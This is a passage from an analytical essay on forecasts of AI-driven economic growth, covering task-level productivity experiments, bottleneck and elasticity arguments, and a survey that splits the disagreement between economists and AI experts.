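A second experiment covered longer and more varied work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, using a screening test that rejected about 90 percent of applicants. They revised financial reports, analysed trial data and assessed contracts, in tasks that took about 26 minutes each. Merali again gave them one of 13 models or none. Each task paid $15, or $30 if the work was graded 5 or higher out of 7.

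Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6 percent. Compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so Merali attributes 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3 percent yearly reduction to compute and the other 3.5 to better algorithms. The paper gives compute's share as 56 percent in one place and 58 percent in another.

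A compute-centric economic model needs this split, but the data barely support it. The margin of error on the effect of a tenfold increase in compute runs from a saving of about 16 percent to a loss of about 6 percent, so compute could explain all of the yearly progress or none of it. Merali also estimated the compute effect among AI users only, but for the yearly effect he included the control group and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the 8 percent is therefore the benefit of having AI at all.

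Merali's estimate for the whole economy, a 20 percent gain over a decade, has further problems. It starts from an 81 percent rise in earnings per minute among participants with AI. That figure uses a baseline of 69 cents a minute, but people without AI earned 98 cents on average, and the rise from there is 50 percent. The average time per task fell by only 6 percent, too little to distinguish from chance, so much of the rise must come from a few people who finished very quickly.

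He then assumes that task times keep falling by 8 percent a year and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade. That gives a productivity gain of 175 percent per task, which he enters in the formula as if it were a cost saving:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

The cost saving on a task cannot exceed 100 percent. A person who does 2.75 times as much work in the same time spends 64 percent less time on each piece, which gives an output gain of 7.2 percent. Using the logarithm of 2.75, which suits large changes better, gives a gain of 11.5 percent.

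The corrected calculation also shows how much the growth of compute would matter if Merali's other estimates are right:

| Models over the next decade | Time saved per task each year | Productivity gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| No better than those in the experiment | None | 6.7% |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | About 6% | 10.1% |
| Compute grows 6.1-fold a year | About 8% | 11.5% |

Holding AI models fixed would understate the gain by almost five points. A large error in the growth of compute would put the estimate off by 1.4 points, or about 2.4 if slower compute growth also slowed algorithmic progress. But the calculation keeps the share of tasks exposed to AI at 20 percent, so better models only speed up work that AI can already help with. Compute-centric modellers expect most of the gain to come from tasks that AI cannot yet do, and an experiment with existing models cannot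 measure that gain.

AI helped much less with what Merali calls agentic tasks, which take several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants with AI earned $1.58 more per minute on analytical tasks but only 34 cents more on agentic ones, and the agentic gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yearly progress also looked slower on agentic tasks (4.8 percent) than on analytical ones (10.7 percent), but the difference nearly disappears (9.6 compared with 10.5 percent) once Merali accounts for participants' backgrounds and experience with AI. Merali gave participants a text chatbot with few tools, so the weak result may not hold for agents that operate software themselves.

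### Quality that did not reach the customer

Merali also asked experts to grade answers that the models produced on their own. On analytical tasks, each tenfold increase in compute raised the model's grade by half a point on a 7-point scale. The best models scored above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and worsened those of the strongest models.

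In this experiment, a correct forecast of what models could do would have poorly predicted the quality of the finished work. A firm could avoid this loss of quality by using the model's answer unchanged, but its managers would first have to trust the answer and decide who is responsible for it. Newer tests of AI on realistic professional work, such as OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's AI Productivity Index, do not measure this loss because, as Merali points out, they generally grade the model's work without a person involved.

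### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Large savings on individual tasks need not produce very fast growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, with enormous uncertainty.

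They recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years before asking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, it would more than quadruple over the same period. At 16.6 percent, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

Moll has also bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 that US real GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that it will. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. At these odds, the fast-growth side should expect to profit only if the chance of such growth is above one in five.

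Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. A textbook growth model produces it easily, because automation replaces labour, which is scarce, with capital, which the economy can build. But they argue that such a model relies on five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
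3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Automating the whole economy requires AI to improve at much more than code and mathematics, where it has advanced fastest. The need for buyers and investment is also hard to meet. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, who would have to spend or invest it.

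Greater capability can reduce output through cyber incidents. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, describes tasks that the rest of the economy depends on as weak links. He warns that damaging a single link can be very costly, for example if someone uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. Neither GATE nor Korinek and colleagues' model includes such losses.

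The condition about research is stricter than necessary. In GATE, AI does no research and total factor productivity never changes, yet growth passes 20 percent when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent growth after full automation, also without further technological progress. Some of the conditions would also tend to occur together, since rapid automation would raise the return on capital and attract investment. Requiring all five therefore makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. The condition about spending is harder to dismiss, because it follows from the way tasks combine into output.

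### Why unlimited output in half the economy only doubles the total

Suppose an economy has two equally important groups of tasks, office work and care work, and starts by producing one unit of each. The elasticity of substitution between them is one half, as in Korinek and colleagues' model. Total output is then:

Y = 1 / (0.5/office + 0.5/care)

If AI raises office output and care stays the same, the results are:

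| Office work | Care work | Total output | Share of spending on office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

The first doubling of office work adds a third to total output. Increasing office work from 10 units to 100 adds 9 percent, and all increases beyond that together add 1 percent. Office work becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, so further improvements add little, and the output of care work limits the total.

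In the table, every worker stays in their old job. If the office workers moved into care and doubled its output, the total would be four units instead of two. In this example, moving workers is therefore worth as much as unlimited AI. It depends on training and hiring, which compute forecasts don't cover.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could advance enormously faster with little change in real GDP growth. One reason is that GDP statistics weight each product's growth by what people spend on it. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI progress and still overestimate measured GDP, although people might value the new abundance more than the statistics suggest.

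### How much the elasticity matters

Economists had made the bottleneck argument about AI before the latest models. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set it out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for what happens when AI makes part of the economy unlimited:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

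Here, s is that part's share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If both are one half, output doubles, as in the example. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so at the same elasticity, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited AI for all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of GDP. The forecast of capability is the same in each row below:

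| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 (close to GATE's value for labour tasks) | 84% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

Historical data could in principle narrow that range, though a better forecast of compute would not. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. But the data come from decades in which machines took over work gradually, and nobody has seen how people substitute between products when one kind of work becomes a thousand times cheaper. In any forecast of large effects, the elasticity deserves as much attention as the compute requirement.

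### When AI can do everything

Bottlenecks limit output less as AI does more of the work, and the limit disappears if AI can do all of it. At an elasticity of one half, unlimited AI would raise output fivefold if it covered 80 percent of the economy, twentyfold at 95 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. They considered nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled this out.

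Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes under full automation, because output in their model then depends on capital alone. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon AI can do the last tasks.

To estimate how far greater capability raises output, Jones and Tonetti measured how much faster machines have improved than people. In US private business, the gap is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If AI continues that trend, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old path. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Projected income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.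 Jones and Tonetti warn that these figures, from a March 2026 draft, may change. A working-paper version followed in November.

The historical trend is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how fast firms automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". When they halve the automation rate it reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

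Critics of the model argue that the past is a poor guide here. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how serious a constraint economists think bottlenecks are. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it cites from Jones's paper.

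The last tasks could also take a long time to automate for reasons unrelated to compute. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, AI learns each task from data that the economy generates, and data from one task can help with another. Even if AI eventually does everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly as full automation approaches. A compute-centric model such as GATE, in which a large enough training run makes every task automatable, leaves out this delay. The delay matters most near full automation, where the economic gains are largest.

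### Adoption and productivity so far

Carollo and colleagues on the Federal Reserve staff found in 2026 that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI little or not at all. McKinsey consultants found that companies are starting to benefit from AI, but that there is a gap between individual gains and the effect on the whole company (Kelly 2026, *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*).

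Such a gap can arise because an analyst who finishes a report in half the time adds nothing to the firm's output until the firm finds the analyst other work or sells more reports. Selling more reports may require new customers, and clients may still take a month to read each one. Better AI can shorten the writing further without affecting any of these steps. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, summarises Jones as expecting rapid progress in AI but only a modest addition to growth for a decade or two.

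Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate US productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the rise mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Brynjolfsson, by contrast, sees gains from AI in the 2025 figures. Bank of America's economists put the present effect at only about 0.1 percent but expect it eventually to be ten times larger, according to Fortune (2026).

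A small effect is what the task formula predicts at today's level of use. With Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 figures for exposure (14 percent) and use (10 percent), labour's share of income at 60 percent and a cost fall of 0.30 on each piece of work, the gain in TFP is:

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25%

That averages about 0.07 points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. Economists cannot detect a change that small in national statistics, because productivity growth can vary by a percentage point or more from year to year.

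The Fed finding therefore cannot show whether AI will add 0.1 or 3 percentage points to growth in the 2030s, since the effect measured in 2026 would be equally small either way. Carollo and colleagues expect large and persistent productivity effects later. The finding does count against models in which output responds almost at once to what AI can do, as in GATE's default run, where the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. It also shows that AI can progress very fast for several years with little effect on the whole economy.

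Firms take years to reorganise around a new system, so modelling compute growth in the early 2030s adds little to a forecast that ends in 2035 but is needed for one that runs to 2045. But the lag could shorten if later systems can take over a whole job without any reorganisation.

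## How much of the disagreement comes from the capability assumption

Today's productivity data fit almost any forecast for the 2030s, so they can't show why the forecasts differ. After comparing the 14 forecasts in his collection, the economist Tom Cunningham concluded in autumn 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and much less over its present effect on the economy, the speed of adoption, or how readily AI services could replace human ones. The same autumn, in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), he called for more bottom-up modelling of capability growth and more forecasts of its economic effects.

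Acemoglu and Korinek, at opposite ends of the range, share much of their theory, since both use task-based models. But in Acemoglu's model AI affects under 5 percent of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume that machines will be able to do all tasks within 20 years in one scenario and within 5 in another.

Cunningham's collection also records what each forecaster wrote about compute. Five of the 14 forecasts discuss growth in compute, and these predict 1.5 to 30 percentage points of extra economic growth a year. The other nine predict at most 1.3. This fits his claim, but it is weak evidence because only two of the five, Korinek and Suh's and GATE, build compute into the model. The other three mention it as background, and one of these three, from the Bank for International Settlements, took its assumed productivity gain from the other two. Economists who already expect fast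 progress are also probably more likely to bring up compute.

### A survey that separates the two questions

Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and 14 co-authors tested Cunningham's claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

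Respondents forecast economic growth twice, first unconditionally and then assuming that AI reaches a given level of capability by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it performed about as reliably as a professional and cost no more. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do and that adoption might lag behind.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
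|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | About half of those that take a day | Nearly all that take up to five days | All, better than any human freelancer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Research | Literature reviews | Rapid but incremental advances | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
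| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

The economists' median overall forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year, which equals the probability-weighted average of the three scenario forecasts. AI experts gave the same overall figure but expected 3.7 percent if progress is rapid. The two groups differed more about the late 2040s. If progress is rapid, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent in that period, and AI experts expected 5.3 percent.

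Economists therefore expect AI that outperforms people at most mental and physical work to add about one percentage point to annual growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that this would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050, but it is far below growth of 30 percent a year. The reason economists gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

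### Splitting the variance

The researchers then asked how much of the spread in forecasts came from different views of AI and how much from different views of the economy. They measured the spread by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and worked in four steps:

1. They fitted a bell curve to each person's low, middle and high growth forecasts, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario.
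2. From the probability that the person gave to rapid progress, they calculated what the overall forecast implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
3. They pooled everyone's curves into one distribution.
4. They divided the variance of that distribution by source.

In step 2, the researchers dropped a few people's answers because they contradicted each other (7 percent of the economists' forecasts for 2025–29). The remaining forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.49 points of growth, which is used in the last column below to convert each share of the variance into points.

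| Source of variance in economists' forecasts for 2025–29 | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.33 |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.60 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 0.33 |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.08 |

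Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about how AI of a given ability would affect growth. Measured in points of growth, they disagree roughly seven times as much about those effects as about which capability scenario will occur.

The last figure in the table is small because it is the product of two modest numbers. Economists expect growth to be about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise, and the probabilities they give that scenario typically differ by about 8 percentage points, so the product is about 0.08 percentage points.

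By the same arithmetic, Cunningham would be right if economists expected rapid progress to add seven percentage points to growth. Their disagreement over its probability would then spread their forecasts by about 0.6 points, as much as their disagreement over effects does now. The researchers make a similar point with two imaginary forecasters. One thinks rapid progress has a 40 percent chance of happening and would bring 8 percent growth, and the other thinks it has a 10 percent chance and would bring 6 percent. Here disagreement over the scenario accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement over effects for 3 percent. The method can therefore detect disagreement about capability, but it finds little among economists because they think capability has a limited effect on growth.

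All four groups produced the same pattern:

| Share of variance from disagreement | Effects, 2025–29 | Scenario, 2025–29 | Effects, 2045–49 | Scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16.1% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 14.3% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 10.8% | 0.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| General public | 17.5% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 0.3% |

A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely had a median overall forecast of 2.6 percent growth, compared with 2.2 percent for the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first expected 3.3 percent and the second 3.5 percent, so those who thought rapid progress more likely did not expect it to produce more growth.

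### The later panel

In February 2026 the researchers put a shorter version of the survey to LEAP, a standing panel of experts. Its economists thought faster progress much more likely than in the main survey. They gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent instead of 10, and the slow scenario 25 percent instead of 40. Their forecast for growth in 2025–29 was still 2.5 percent, and their forecast if the rapid scenario happened was 3.0 percent, slightly lower than the main survey's 3.3 percent.

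This is weaker support for the main finding than it first appears. Beliefs about AI moved a long way and growth forecasts didn't, but by the economists' own scenario forecasts, the new probabilities should have raised overall growth by only about 0.15 points. A change that small is easy to lose when people answer in round numbers. The panel also included different people, so the change in probabilities may not mean that anyone changed their mind. For the late 2040s, its economists were more optimistic, with an overall forecast of 3.0 percent instead of 2.5.

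The panel's computer scientists and economists disagree more about the economy than about AI. If progress is rapid, the computer scientists expect growth of 5.0 percent in 2025–29, two points more than the economists, but they think rapid progress is slightly less likely (15 percent compared with 20).

### What the scenarios leave out

Several features of the survey make disagreement about capability look smaller than it is, most obviously that the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed most about the slow one. A quarter of them gave it a probability below 17 percent and a quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Moving the 43-point difference from moderate to slow progress lowers expected growth by about 0.26 points, while the lower and upper quartiles of economists' overall forecasts are one point apart. Separating the two scenarios would raise the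 contribution of capability from 0.3 to perhaps 2 percent of the variance, still far below 16 percent.

The dates are a bigger problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. An economist who expected ordinary growth of 2.5 percent through 2028 and 7 percent in 2029 would have reported an average of only 3.4 percent. The forecast for 2045–49 avoids this, but the scenarios don't specify what AI can do after 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the researchers' method would count that as disagreement about economics.

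The researchers acknowledge that respondents may also have read the same scenario differently. One person may imagine AI that only just meets the description of rapid progress, while another imagines AI far beyond it. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because respondents who explained their answers tended to depart from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

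The economists' other answers give some reason for doubt. In the rapid scenario they expect AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours by 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and TFP to grow by 2.0 percent a year, about one percentage point faster than recently. With labour at 60 percent of income, those figures imply that AI saves roughly 40 percent of the time on each hour it assists, about as much as professionals saved on short writing tasks with ChatGPT in 2023. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that many economists forecast the effects of a good assistant even though the scenario describes AI that outperforms people.

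The way the researchers presented the questions could also have made the answers more alike. The growth question came with a chart of past growth, and the researchers suggest that respondents may have relied on it too much. The scenario question came with the average answers of an earlier expert panel, which had given the rapid scenario 22 percent. Respondents who were unsure about AI could have started from those averages, reducing the measured disagreement about capability.

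Finally, the survey could hardly record the views of people who expect an AI takeoff. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which leaves years for further progress before the date of the scenarios. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent a year to keep outliers from dominating the variance, so a forecast of 30 percent counted as 10. They asked for medians too, so someone who gave a 10 percent chance to growth of 30 percent, and otherwise expected 2.5 percent, would report about 2.5 percent even though their average forecast was more than 5.

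These objections cast more doubt on the 0.3 percent figure than on the broader finding. Even for the late 2040s, long after AI has overtaken people at most work in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent. Different beliefs about AI's abilities in 2045 could explain part of the gap between that forecast and a takeoff model's. But an economist who accepts the scenario's description and still forecasts 3.5 percent must think that something other than AI's abilities will hold the economy back.

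### Gaps among people and gaps among models

Karger and Cunningham were also explaining different disagreements. Karger's survey shows why one economist forecasts growth of 2 percent and another 3 percent, while Cunningham tried to explain why Acemoglu's calculation adds 0.07 percentage points to growth and GATE adds about 27.

A person's forecast is an average or a median over many possible futures, while a model's output shows what follows from one set of assumptions. The GDP gains in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios differ by a factor of twenty, but that spread is not a disagreement among the people who built the model. Erdil, who started the GATE project, does not expect the growth that its default run predicts. The range of published models therefore overstates how much people disagree. The survey understates it, because its 52 AI experts likely included few people who build takeoff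 models.

Some people who take explosive growth seriously are still unsure whether highly capable AI would be enough to cause it. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 only about even odds if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

The source of the gap between models depends on which ones we compare. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range to three questions: whether AI will master the tasks it now finds hard, whether regulation and institutional habits will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. The first question is about capability and separates Acemoglu from Korinek. The second separates Goldman Sachs, at 1.5 points a year, from the OECD, at about 0.5. Both accept that AI does useful work but differ over how quickly the economy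 can absorb it, so Cunningham's claim does not fit them well. The third involves both capability and economics, because automated researchers would sustain faster growth only if they multiplied faster than new ideas became harder to find.

The commentary also puts the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold, but that figure comes from dividing Korinek's yearly growth rate by Acemoglu's ten-year total. The yearly gap is about 250-fold, and few differences of opinion about regulation or habit could produce one that large.

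### Changing the inputs to Acemoglu's formula

One way to see what capability contributes is to keep Acemoglu's formula and change what goes into it. The calculation that follows is an illustration, with inputs that no published forecast uses. Suppose that within ten years AI affects half of all tasks, instead of his 4.6 percent, and halves their cost, instead of cutting it by 14.4 percent:

TFP gain over ten years: 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, or 25 percent

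Growth per year: 1.25^(1/10) − 1 = 0.023, or 2.3 percent

With these inputs, Acemoglu's formula, known for its small forecasts, gives a result 34 times as large as his original one. That would be well above Goldman Sachs's forecast and close to the 2.1 points a year of TFP growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

But these inputs combine better AI with wider adoption. To isolate capability, we can keep Acemoglu's assumption that firms find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of what AI can do. If AI could do every task in the economy at half the cost, the gain would then be 0.23 × 0.50, or 11.5 percent over ten years. That is about 1.1 points a year, which is 16 times his forecast but still about 26 points a year short of GATE.

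The formula is also inaccurate for changes this large. If half of all tasks cost half as much, the same goods as before take 75 percent of the resources, so the economy can produce 1/0.75 times as much, a gain of 33 percent instead of 25. The gain is larger still if customers buy more of what has become cheaper. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, and with the workers and equipment that AI frees moving to other tasks, it is:

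1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × √0.5)² − 1 = 0.37, or 37 percent

At an elasticity of 1 it would be 41 percent. With Acemoglu's own inputs, the same corrections raise his forecast from 0.66 percent to at most about 0.7 percent, so the approximation does not explain why his forecast is small.

The table adds the remaining steps towards 30 percent. It assumes that capital grows in proportion to output and that labour earns 60 percent of income.

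| Assumption, each added to the one before | Total gain | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% of TFP over ten years | 0.07 points |
| AI affects half of all tasks and halves their cost | 25% of TFP over ten years | 2.3 points |
| An exact calculation replaces the formula | 37% of TFP over ten years | 3.2 points |
| Capital grows in proportion to output | 70% of GDP over ten years | 5.4 points |
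| The whole change takes two years instead of ten | 70% of GDP over two years | 30 points |

The last step, about speed, has the largest effect. It requires AI to improve fast, but that is far from enough, because firms would also have to reorganise half of all work in two years. The capital stock, worth about 3.5 years of GDP, would have to grow by 70 percent, which would take nearly everything the economy produced in those two years. Growth would then fall back to normal unless AI took over more tasks.

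Sustained growth of 30 percent a year requires more, because the tasks that AI has not changed limit total output. If AI did half of all tasks at no cost, output would level off at about ten times its starting level on the same assumptions, but a decade of 30 percent growth requires an almost fourteenfold increase. AI would also have to do nearly all the remaining tasks, including physical ones, without people, as it eventually does in GATE and in Korinek and Suh's model.

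Changing the capability assumption therefore has very different effects in different models. In Acemoglu's formula, keeping his adoption rate but replacing his other inputs with AI that can do every task at half the cost adds about one percentage point a year. In GATE, raising AI's share of tasks from 10 to 30 percent in three years instead of twelve adds 10 points or more. The capability assumption doesn't explain a fixed share of the gap between the two forecasts, because its effect depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how quickly they can add capital.

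This also explains how Cunningham and the survey can both be right. Some economists believe that slow adoption and bottlenecks will hold growth to 3 or 4 percent whatever AI can do. They have little reason to argue about AI's abilities, and their forecasts in the survey barely depend on them. People who expect firms to adopt AI almost at once, and expect it to replace workers entirely, can have growth forecasts 20 points apart because they disagree about when AI will be able to do this.
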